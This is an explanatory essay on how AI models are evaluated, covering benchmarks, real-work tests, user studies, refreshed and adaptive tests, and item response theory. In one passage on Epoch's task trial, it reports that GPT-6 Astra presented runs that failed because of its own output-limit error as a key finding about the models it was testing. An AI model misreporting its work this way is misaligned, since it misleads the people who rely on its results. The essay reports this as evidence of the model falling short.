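The squared rank differences add up to 24, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 144/120, or −0.2. At face value, models that rank higher on the public version tend to rank slightly lower on the extended one. But this is mostly because Fable 5 moves from last to first, and without it the correlation is 0.6. The other four models are within 1.5 points of each other on the public version, so their order there may be due to chance. Every model also scores 13 to 27 points lower on the extended version, which could be because it is harder. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, and Mercor benefits if public scores look unreliable.

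Patel and colleagues rely on a larger case, a contest in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. The organisers ranked entries on a public leaderboard and then on a hidden evaluation. In the planning track, the two rankings of 20 teams had a correlation of 0.69. In the execution track, with 13 teams, the correlation was −0.13, but the 95% interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45, which is consistent with anything from a strong reversal to moderate agreement. Patel and colleagues call the second result "suggestive only" but later count it as partial support for their position. They also cite the ImageNet replication as a case of ranks falling, although the models in it kept their ranks as their accuracy fell.

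The planning result is more reliable. The public ranking was a fair guide to the hidden ranking, but public scores were not a fair guide to hidden scores, which were 11.3 points lower on average. The 20 teams also had only eight different public scores, so many were tied and had no real order to preserve.

Patel and colleagues suggest testing the idea with three kinds of change. The mildest is to hold back some of the benchmark's own tasks, though they admit that passing this test would prove little. A harder one is to rank agents on five types of equipment and check the order on a sixth, so that a ranking based on equipment such as chillers must also hold for hydraulic pumps. The hardest is to reword the requests, rename the machines, or add irrelevant details. They say they will publish their position as refuted if its conditions fail. One condition is that the correlation stays below 0.85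 under at least two of these changes.

They also want a new score for each system:

PV = α × (mean score) − β × (variation in rank across the changed tests) − γ × (spread of scores across tasks)

Nobody has yet fitted the weights α, β and γ, so the method is still a sketch. It would score a steady system higher than an erratic one with the same average, which many buyers would like.

Even if a benchmark and a hidden test rank models identically, the benchmark may not predict how the models rank in deployment. For example, two sets of billing questions could produce the same ranking while both leave out refunds. Supporting a claim about deployment requires comparing the benchmark ranking with a ranking from deployment. Such rankings are scarce because a company that launches one of 20 models never finds out how the other 19 would have done.

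### Real tasks, marked by people who do the work

A cheaper substitute is to give models the work and mark the results as if an employee had handed them in. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the basic method, which is to pick tasks that people regularly do at work, test AI on them, and repeat the test as models improve. In October 2026 Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from graphic design to planning research. Mantell and Stewart explain in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that each model got about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

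In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each produced work that met 65% of an employee's marking criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye are firm that this is a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

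Newer versions of both models also fell short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

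So even a record benchmark score did not guarantee work that Epoch would accept from its staff. The evidence is limited, though, because the October round had only 11 tasks, and one or two of them could heavily affect a model's average. Epoch also chose the tasks and set the standard itself, and not everyone shares its idea of a good chart.

Other testers choose quite different work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, worked with 14 specialist data suppliers to create 206 tasks in fields where it expects the best models to matter most, such as chip design, quantitative trading and biology. It deliberately left out government and real estate. So a buyer who asks which model is better at "real work" has to specify whose work they mean.

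Two tests of real work can also give the same model very different absolute scores. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. Fable 5 has since scored 15.8%, compared with 78.6% on the public GDPval. Both tests are supposed to represent economically valuable work, but they contain different kinds of it and grade it differently, and neither score is the share of work that Fable 5 can do.

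#### Measuring the people too

Benchmark scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a person would score. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) describes how Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified tasks from its accounting benchmark. The accountants averaged about 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts across four tasks, finishing each attempt in under ten minutes. Most human attempts took between half an hour and three hours.

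An average of 37% is surprisingly low for licensed accountants. Firms don't usually keep people who get most of their work wrong, so the tasks or the marking probably differ from these accountants' work at the office, where they can ask a colleague or copy last year's file. The study shows that a frontier model beats junior accountants on well-defined tasks of moderate length, but it is weaker evidence on whether a firm could do without them.

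An average also hides how bad the failures are. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT Codex 5.2 write 20 entries for a 2016 statistics competition. Each entry was a script to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 partly simulated datasets, which contestants couldn't see in advance. Three of the scripts didn't run. Eight did about as well as the middling human entries, and none matched the best. Five gave badly wrong estimates, and two of those had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations, when an effect of 0.8 standard deviations counts as large.

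Those two scripts are arguably the least dangerous, since nobody would believe their results. A third was off by about 3 standard deviations, and a busy manager might well have believed it. The human entrants were specialists who had chosen to compete, and newer models have overtaken Codex 5.2, so the comparison with experts is dated. The method is still worth copying, because giving a model the same task 20 times shows a buyer how much its results on that task vary, which one attempt at each of 20 tasks can't show.

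#### Fixes that pass and fixes that get merged

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects behind SWE-bench Verified whether they would accept each of 296 fixes written by AI agents into the main code. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests. Some of the rejected fixes were poorly written or broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem.

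Maintainers are not always consistent. When METR showed them the original human fixes, which the projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%. After METR adjusted for this, the agents' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below their benchmark score on average. Human contributors can normally respond to a reviewer's comments, but the agents could not, so the study probably understates how much of their work could get merged if they could.

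### Where the scores were right

Testing also had some successes in these studies. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The test that led to this deployment used the real task and the employer's own standard.

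General benchmarks predicted results reasonably well in October too. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had similar scores on Epoch's index, 166 and 169, and tied on Epoch's tasks. METR's maintainers accepted more fixes from newer models, as the benchmark predicted, but the acceptance rate rose more slowly than the scores.

Scores for a single field can also show what an overall score hides. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee splits Epoch's index by subject and finds that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. The weakness persisted when Kan and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra's successor on their own tasks. They ranked the successor first overall but called it bad at software engineering. A company that wanted a coding agent would have learned more from the software score than from the overall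 one.

Mercor's extended GDPval ranks Fable 5 above Opus 4.8, while the public GDPval ranks Opus 4.8 higher. The Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, agrees with Mercor's version: Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8. This gives the extended GDPval some support, but it is at most a hint because it comes from one pair of models with different scaffolds.

### When people use the system

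Everything so far concerns work that a model does alone. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that evaluators should measure utility, the change in what a person can do because they used the AI:

utility = capability after − capability before

"Before" here can mean either the same person working without help at the same point in time, or the person as they were before they ever used the tool. A student might write better essays with a chatbot but, a year later, write worse ones without it than they did before they started using it. The chatbot would look good only in the first comparison.

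Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases in which models scored well but were not useful in practice. In one, a widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis had done well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. Mondal and Bhardwaj were looking for failures, so their collection can't show how common such failures are.

#### Medical advice

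Bean also led a randomised study of the public's use of chatbots, published as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). About 1,300 people in the UK read descriptions of medical problems and decided what might be wrong and where to seek help, if anywhere. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

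The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3% when given the descriptions directly. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Users often left out details that the model needed, and when a model mentioned the right condition, they didn't always pick it out from the other suggestions.

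The participants were describing illnesses they were only acting out, and a person with real chest pain might describe it more or less carefully. The models are also old now, and a newer one may be better at asking for details the user forgot to mention. Still, both parts of the study used the same models and medical problems. Changing who described the problem and who had to use the answer lowered accuracy in naming the medical condition by about 60 percentage points. The broadband company's test also leaves out the step of getting details from the user, because it supplies the account details with every question.

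#### Developers with and without AI

In METR's best-known trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI made experienced programmers faster. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

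That result is now out of date. The tools dated from early 2025, the developers knew their code unusually well, and the confidence interval around the 19% estimate ran from 2% to 39%. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) reports on a second trial, which METR began later in 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits an estimated 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no change.

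METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger than the trial measured. Some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI on half their tasks, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. As the tool became more useful, it became harder to find people willing to work without it, so the trial could no longer reliably compare work done with and without AI.

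### A trial in deployment

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening provides direct evidence of how AI performs in real use. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown that AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

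The researchers also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, which had either been missed or grown quickly. These were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not appreciably worse on this measure, so the result counts in its favour, but it does not prove that AI reduces the number of these cancers. The result also comes from one country's screening programme, and a clinic with less experienced radiologists might do better or worse.

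Unlike a benchmark of labelled scans, the trial tested the AI together with the radiologists who used it, on the patients they would have seen anyway. It took years because cancers that appear between screenings can't all be counted until the next screening is due. Screening software changes slowly enough for the results to still be useful by then. But the broadband company is choosing among language models that their developers replace every few months, so by the end of a similar trial, the model it tested would no longer be sold.

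<!-- Editor's note, not for print: The chatbot medical study, the three METR studies and the mammography trial had no pages supplied; their details come from memory or the background summary and need checking against the originals. -->

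## Tests whose questions are refreshed or generated

A benchmark takes hours or days to run, so testers can try each new model as it comes out. But by the time a model is on sale, its training data may include last year's test, and the prices, laws and software versions in that test may be out of date. Some test makers therefore take new questions from recent material, some write a program to generate them, and some ask people to write questions that current models get wrong.

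### New questions from recent sources

Programming contests supply new problems every week, with answers that a computer can check. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 problems that three contest websites published between May 2023 and May 2024, and recorded the date of each contest. It scores a model only on problems that appeared after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, or after its release if the developer hasn't disclosed a cutoff. A fair comparison of two models needs problems newer than both cutoffs, which leaves fewer problems to use. For example, only 349 of the 511 date from September 2023 or later.

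To pass, a model's program has to give the right output on all of a problem's hidden tests, which number about 17 on average. Jain and colleagues used the websites' own tests where they could get them, and otherwise had GPT-4-Turbo write small programs that generate test inputs. They left out problems that had pictures, had several correct answers, or were too hard for the models of the time, so the benchmark covers the part of contest programming that is easiest to mark.

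Publication dates also help expose contamination. DeepSeek's scores fell sharply on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, and GPT-4o's fell on those published after October 2023, its stated training cutoff. Harder contests would have lowered both models' scores at the same time, so the different dates suggest that the drops reflect what was in each model's training data.

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) covers more subjects, with 1,000 questions on mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. In several tasks, a program alters a recent text and the model has to restore it. The original text is the answer key, so nobody has to judge the result. One task adds spelling mistakes to the abstract of a new scientific paper, and another shuffles the sentences of a new film's plot summary.

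This method works only where a single right answer exists, and White and colleagues admit that they can't score a request such as a travel guide to Hawaii. Even for some tasks they do score, the scoring leaves out what a user would care about most. When a model summarises a recent newspaper article, the grader checks only whether the summary obeys instructions such as a word limit, so a misleading summary that follows them would pass.

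White and colleagues replace about a sixth of the questions in each update, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, and keep the new ones private for a month. Across the first two updates, the rankings before and after had a correlation above 0.997. The first update added 90 questions to about 900, and the second replaced 132 out of 1,000. Because roughly nine questions in ten stayed the same, the rankings should be almost identical, so the correlation is weak evidence that refreshing a test preserves its ranking.

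All this takes work every month, so later projects automate it. *MMBench-Live* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that updates a test about images, and *LiveSearchBench* (2025) describes a program that turns streams of real-world edits into search questions. Answer checkers and task software need upkeep too. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied Terminal-Bench and found that newer models can discover valid solutions that the old answer checkers reject, and that changes in the surrounding software can break a task that used to work. They call the backlog of such faults "benchmark maintenance debt".

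### Answers computed by a program

A template is a question with blanks in it, plus a formula for the answer. The broadband company could use this one:

*[Name] pays £p a month for broadband. After k months the price rises by r%. How much does [Name] pay over 12 months?*

The program fills in the blanks and calculates the answer as

p × k + p × (1 + r/100) × (12 − k)

With p = 30, k = 6 and r = 10, the customer pays £180 for the first six months and £198 for the rest, a total of £378. With p = 47, k = 5 and r = 7, the amounts are £235 and £352.03, a total of £587.03. Both versions require the same reasoning, but memorising "£378" does not help a model answer the second.

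The template also needs limits on its numbers. If the program picks k = 14, the formula counts minus two months at the higher price and gives a plausible but meaningless answer of £354. A mistake in the formula would be worse because it would spoil the answer key for every question the template generates.

The two versions above also differ in difficulty, since 47 × 1.07 × 7 is harder than 33 × 6. A similar difference mattered in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which turned 100 school mathematics questions from GSM8K into templates. Each template fixes the constraints and the solution procedure but lets names, numbers and other details vary (*LPDS*, 2026). *GSM-Symbolic* generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models. Most did worse on the new versions than on the originals, which the paper took as a sign that the models couldn't really reason. The choice of numbers made a large difference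 by itself. Gemma 2 9B's scores on the best and worst of the 50 sets were more than 12 points apart.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the same models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The generated questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, a difference the first study had dismissed. After they controlled for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, they could find no better explanation than patterns learnt from training data.

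One hundred original questions are too few to detect a modest drop, so a non-significant result doesn't prove that a model's score held up. The models are also old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters. Still, the first study's broad conclusion went well beyond its evidence. Anyone who writes templates should check that the new numbers are no harder than the old ones.

*Static Benchmarks Are Broken*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that tests generated at the moment of use eliminate contamination by construction. This is true of the exact questions, but a developer can still generate a million practice questions from the same template, which is an efficient way to train on the test task.

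A program can also keep an answer key up to date when the question stays the same. *Skill-Based Agentic Evaluation for Real-Time Data Science Tasks* (Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was done at Adobe, where analysts ask an agent about constantly changing data. The test stores a short program instead of a fixed answer, and the program calculates the right answer from the live data while the agent works on the same question. A language model then compares the agent's answer with the program's. On 53 test cases, the model's pass-or-fail verdicts correlated at 0.43 with those of human experts, compared with 0.33 when it had an answer key in ordinary language and −0.38 when it had no key.

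A correlation of 0.43 is still only moderate, and 53 cases are too few for the gap between the two answer keys to be strong evidence. But the method suits the broadband company, because the right answer to "how much do I owe?" changes whenever a payment arrives, and a stored query to the accounts database would return the updated amount.

### Questions written to defeat a model

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes an early attempt to keep a test hard by using people. On a website, a person writes an example and immediately sees how a current model handles it. For instance, to test whether a model can tell praise from complaint, the person edits a real product review until the model misreads it. Other people then check that the model was wrong, not the writer. Researchers train a better model on the collected examples, and people try to fool that model in the next round.

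Confirmed model errors made up between 33% and 44% of the examples in the first four tasks. Models that scored above 90% on older tests of whether one sentence follows from another scored no higher than 50% on the later rounds of an adversarial version.

These figures don't estimate how often a model fails in use, because the writers were trying to make it fail. If the broadband company's staff spent an afternoon trying to trick the model into promising refunds, they would learn what can go wrong, but not how often it does. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) warns that such tests may overemphasise rare events and concentrate on a few weaknesses of whichever model the writers were trying to fool. Kiela and colleagues acknowledge both risks, and recommend mixing in naturally collected examples and testing on all past rounds. They also expect costs to rise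 as models get harder to fool. An example already cost about $1 to write and check, compared with 50 to 64 cents for ordinary test data.

### How quickly results go out of date

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured how much the age of test material affects scores. They used 12 datasets of dated items, such as patents, court decisions, medical papers and software vulnerability reports. The 19 models were 13 open models plus versions of six of them with extended reasoning switched on. They calculated a separate score for each year or month of material instead of one overall average.

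The dates refer to the material, not to when the test took place. If a model's score differs between items from 2015 and items from 2024, the difference comes from the items, not from a change in the model. Scores can rise or fall as the material gets newer. GPT-5.6, which was tested separately, did better on questions about more recent news but worse at matching citations in more recent scientific papers.

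Thomas and colleagues then used each model's score on older material to predict its score on newer material. The error rose steadily as the gap grew from one year to eight, and from one month to 48, with no particular age at which a result stopped being useful.

They went on to compare several ways of forecasting the next score. Suppose a model scores 60, 62, 65 and 69 on four successive years of material, then 71 on the fifth. The average of the past scores, which is what a normal benchmark reports, is 64 and misses by 7 points. The latest score misses by 2. A compromise called exponential smoothing updates a running forecast:

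new forecast = α × latest score + (1 − α) × previous forecast

With α = 0.5 and a first forecast of 60, the forecast moves to 61, 63 and then 66, which misses by 5. Smoothing reacts more slowly to a real trend, but a single odd result distorts the forecast less. The most elaborate method was Chronos-2, a model built to extrapolate series of numbers. The table gives the average errors of these methods in percentage points.

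| Forecast | 12 datasets, yearly | 10 datasets, monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| Latest score only | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

Using only the latest score cut the average error by about a third at yearly resolution, a fifth at monthly resolution, and 45.1% on LiveCodeBench. The first two reductions are small in absolute terms, since a third of 3 points is only 1 point. The reduction on LiveCodeBench is 7 points, which could easily affect a decision. That figure comes from the published scores of 28 other models on problems up to April 2025.

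Thomas and colleagues tested whether contamination explained the LiveCodeBench result, since leaked problems would inflate a model's older scores. When they used only months after each model's training cutoff, both for the history and for the month being predicted, predicting from the latest score still gave 39% less error than predicting from the long-run average. Contest problems may have changed in difficulty, but a buyer who relied on the long-run average would have been wrong whatever the cause.

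#### Choosing a model from a forecast

Thomas and colleagues also tested whether better forecasts lead to better choices. For every possible shortlist of a given size from the 19 models, they picked the model with the highest forecast and checked which one did best on the next period's material. They counted a choice as poor if the chosen model was more than two points behind the best. At yearly resolution, the methods that gave more weight to recent results made about half as many poor choices as the plain average.

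The plain average did worst on the task of sorting scientific papers into subjects by their titles. It ranked Llama 3.1 70B first in all 11 test years, although Qwen3 32B with extended reasoning was the best model in 10 of them. Llama's lead on the older papers was large enough to keep its average the highest.

The monthly results were less straightforward. Relying on the latest month gave smaller errors than the plain average but led to worse choices. To find out why, Thomas and colleagues split each forecast's error in two:

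error for one model = average error across all models + remainder for that model

If next month's harder questions lower every model's score by five points, every forecast will be five points too high, but the models' ranking won't change. Removing this shared error cut the latest month's advantage over the plain average from 19.8% to 3.3%, while Chronos-2 kept an advantage of 23.3%, and its forecasts also led to better model choices. One month's results are probably too noisy to separate close rivals. The broadband company should record the date of each test question and give recent months more weight, but it shouldn't pick a supplier on last month's scores alone.

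The paper predicts the score on later items from the same datasets, although it describes its target as performance in deployment. Most of those items require a category, a citation or a short answer, and no users took part.

### When the test changes between two scores

If a model scores 80% in January and its successor scores 74% in June, after the test makers have replaced most of the questions, the new model may be worse or the new questions may be harder. On LiveBench, the average score of the models that had taken every version was about 1.2% lower after the first two updates, as one would expect when the easiest tasks are replaced first.

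The simplest precaution is to label every score with the benchmark version used. *M-GATE* (2026), which presents a multilingual benchmark, treats scores as comparable only within a version and keeps old scores under the version that produced them. Such labels are accurate, but readers can't use them to see how a retired model compares with a new one. White and colleagues instead rerun 40 to 50 models on each month's new questions, which allows that comparison as long as the older models are still available.

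Scores can also change when the test stays the same. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) gave the same set of about 100 small tests to leading models every day for two weeks in August 2026, and the top three often swapped places. Developers alter models after release, but a model's answers also vary from one run to the next, and with 100 tests, one changed answer moves a score by about a point.

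#### Anchor items

Exam boards have long had a remedy for changing papers, which is to carry some questions over unchanged. These anchor items show how two groups of candidates compare on the same material, so the examiners can work out how much harder the rest of the paper has become. In this invented example, 100 anchor items appear in both versions of a test:

| | Anchor items | Other questions |
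|---|---|---|
| Model A, January version | 80% | 82% |
| Model B, June version | 84% | 73% |

Model B looks 9 points worse on the questions that aren't anchors. But model A scored 2 points higher on January's questions than on the anchors, while model B scored 11 points lower on June's questions than on the anchors, which suggests that June's questions are about 13 points harder than January's. Model A would then have scored about 69% on June's questions, 4 points below model B.

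The calculation assumes that the gap between the two models is the same on every kind of question. It also needs many anchors, because with only 100, a 4-point lead could easily be luck. A bigger problem is that the anchors are the oldest questions in the test, so they have had the most time to leak. If model B trained on them, its 84% is too high and the correction makes it look better than it is. Test makers therefore have to keep the anchors secret and replace them a few at a time. More exact methods estimate the difficulty of each question separately, as adaptive tests do.

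LiveBench already carries over about five-sixths of its questions at each update, and these could serve as anchors.

### Whether old and new questions rank models alike

In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new tests of safety, privacy, hallucination and excessive refusal, and compared the resulting rankings with those of an existing leaderboard. For safety, a language model wrote harmful requests based on documented incidents, and automatic checks removed unsuitable ones. The researchers then favoured requests on which models disagreed. This makes the absolute scores hard to interpret but suits a comparison of rankings.

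Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of model pairs ranked in the same order on both tests minus the share ranked in opposite orders. For safety, τ was −0.016, so the old ranking did not predict the new one.

The old safety score averages nine tests. Seven measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two measure whether its output contains harmful language, which is a different ability. When Deniz and colleagues compared the new ranking with the average of the seven refusal tests, so that both measured the same thing, τ rose to 0.670, which is fairly good agreement. Fresh wording was therefore not the main reason for the lower τ.

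They conclude that mixing abilities is a general weakness of safety leaderboards, but their check on a second leaderboard, HELM Safety, only partly supports this. Across the ten models that both tests covered, agreement with the new ranking was slightly higher for HELM's full average (0.60) than for its refusal tests alone (0.51). The hallucination rankings changed even less, and the top four of the 14 models in the main comparison kept their places.

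Generated tests don't agree perfectly with each other either. Deniz and colleagues ran their generator three times and report consistency of 0.97 for safety and 0.87 for hallucination, on a scale where unrelated rankings would score 0.5. These scores convert back to τ values of 0.93 and 0.74. For hallucination, two fresh batches of questions would rank about one in eight pairs of models in opposite orders.

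### Fresh questions and real tasks

Some refreshed tests come close to real work. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists several that keep collecting recent bug reports from real software projects. These tests are realistic because of where their tasks come from, and a fixed set of the same bug reports would have been just as realistic when it was released. A contest problem from last week is new to every model, but it is less like real work because it has a complete description and one correct output.

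The best evidence that scores on a refreshed test track what users want comes from White and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.91 between LiveBench scores and ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. These votes show which answer people preferred, but they don't measure whether it solved their problem.

The broadband company could use its template to write new questions every morning, with this month's prices and a correct answer to each. The questions would be up to date and no model would have seen them, but each would still state the price, the month and the size of the increase, which customers rarely do.

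## Tests that choose each question by the model's earlier answers

An adaptive test chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers. On a fixed benchmark, every model gets the same questions, so a strong model answers hundreds that it was almost certain to get right.

The method comes from educational measurement, where its pioneers included Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service and David Weiss of the University of Minnesota. Nursing and medical licensing exams use it today. AI researchers have borrowed the procedure and the statistics behind it.

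### How much one question is worth

Those statistics are called item response theory. A plain percentage treats all questions alike, but item response theory gives each question its own difficulty. The two-parameter version gives the probability P that a test-taker passes an item as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability. Zero is usually the average of a reference group, and one unit is one standard deviation.
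- b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. A test-taker whose ability equals b passes half the time.
- a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of passing rises as ability moves past b.
- exp is the exponential function.

Testers estimate a and b in advance from the answers of many earlier test-takers, a step they call calibration. They can then calculate how much an item would reveal about a particular test-taker. This quantity is the item's information:

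information = a² × P × (1 − P)

If a model passes an item with a = 1.5 half the time, the item's information is 2.25 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5625. If the model passes it 95% of the time, because the item's difficulty is about two units below the model's ability, the information is 2.25 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.107. The tester would need roughly five of these easy items to learn as much as from one that matches the model's ability.

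Information adds up over a test, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.3 requires about 11.1 units of information, or 20 well-matched items or 104 of the easy ones.

### The testing loop

An adaptive test repeats a short cycle:

1. Start from a guess, usually average ability, and ask a question of about that difficulty.
2. Update the estimate of ability from all the answers so far.
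3. Find the unused question with the most information at the new estimate, and ask it.
4. Stop when the standard error falls below a chosen limit, or when the test reaches its maximum length.

Suppose every item has a discrimination (a) of 1.5 and abilities follow a bell curve around zero. If a model passes a first item of difficulty 0, its estimated ability rises to about 0.5. If it then fails an item of difficulty 0.5, the estimate falls to about 0.1. Later answers move the estimate less and less.

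Real systems add a few precautions. ATLAS, which Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) present in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, picks each question at random from the five most informative ones so that it doesn't overuse the same few. It also asks at least 30 questions before it stops.

The calculation uses only an item's difficulty and discrimination, and doesn't account for whether a customer would ever ask such a question. Adaptive choice can therefore make a score more precise, and can separate strong models if the pool has hard enough items, but it can't make the test more realistic than the pool.

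### How many questions it saves

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues tried the method on 38 models in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), using 2,815 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese medical exam. The questions were not public, and their difficulty estimates came from the answers of more than 40,000 medical students. The adaptive test stopped when the standard error of a model's ability estimate fell to about 0.3. It used 37 questions on average, 1.3% of the pool, and its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full set. Testing a model took about eight minutes instead of nearly seven hours.

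Most of that saving comes from accepting a wider margin of error, which anyone can do by asking fewer questions. It is fairer to compare adaptive and random selection at the same precision. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, random selection then needed 89 questions and the adaptive test needed 58, about a third fewer.

The pool was also too easy for the best models. The hardest question had a difficulty of 1.44, while OpenAI's o1 had an estimated ability of 2.25. In the adaptive test, o1 answered 73 questions, about twice the average, and got 90% of them right. A well-matched test would have kept its score near 50%.

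The paper reports that the adaptive test ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full set, which looks too good. On the full set, o1 beat the next model by only about one question out of 2,815, and several other pairs of models were nearly as close. Tests of a few dozen questions should have swapped some of those pairs, so the published table may contain a mistake. If it does, the correlation of 0.988 could also be too high.

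The advantage of adaptive selection over random selection also shrinks as tests get longer. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on eight safety benchmarks. With ten questions, adaptive selection estimated the full scores of three benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than random selection. By 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, concludes that no single proportion of questions is always safe to drop.

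An adaptive test also has to wait for each answer before choosing the next question, whereas a fixed test can send all its questions at once. The broadband company's 500 questions cost little to run and mark, so the saving from asking fewer hardly matters. It would matter if a billing specialist had to spend ten minutes marking each answer.

### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

Dynamic Boundary Evaluation automates the writing of new questions when the pool runs out of hard ones. It searches for prompts that a given model passes about half the time. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, built it for four behaviours: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following instructions with constraints, and keeping a correct answer when a user disputes it.

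They first set up a scale for each behaviour. Nine open models, with between 4 and 72 billion parameters, answered each candidate prompt 40 times. The researchers kept the prompts that at least one of the nine passed between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 183 to 416 per behaviour. They then estimated difficulties with a simpler formula, the Rasch model, which gives every item the same discrimination:

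P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A new model starts with an ordinary adaptive test on these prompts. If its ability seems to lie outside the range of the nine reference models, a search begins. The search program takes a plain request and adds complications, such as a length limit or a role-play setting. It tries the result on the model several times and gives it a reward of

r = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

where p is the share of attempts the model passed. A prompt passed half the time earns 1, one passed 70% of the time earns 0.6, and one always passed earns nothing. The program returns more often to requests and complications that have earned high rewards, and adds more complications when prompts prove too easy. Afterwards the nine reference models answer the new prompts too, which puts them on the existing scale.

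When Wang and colleagues ran the search on each of the nine reference models, stronger models got harder prompts, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.97. The search sometimes missed its target pass rate of 50%. On harmful requests, for example, the prompts it found for one small DeepSeek model had a predicted pass rate of 83%.

The more important test used five models from families that were not among the nine. Of the 20 combinations of these models with the four behaviours, seven fell outside the reference range, and the researchers completed the search for six. Falcon-H1R-7B, for instance, refused harmful requests more reliably than any reference model. Its estimated ability was 4.91 on the short adaptive test and 3.60 on the full set of old prompts. With 47 new prompts added to each, the estimates nearly agreed, at 3.12 and 3.28.

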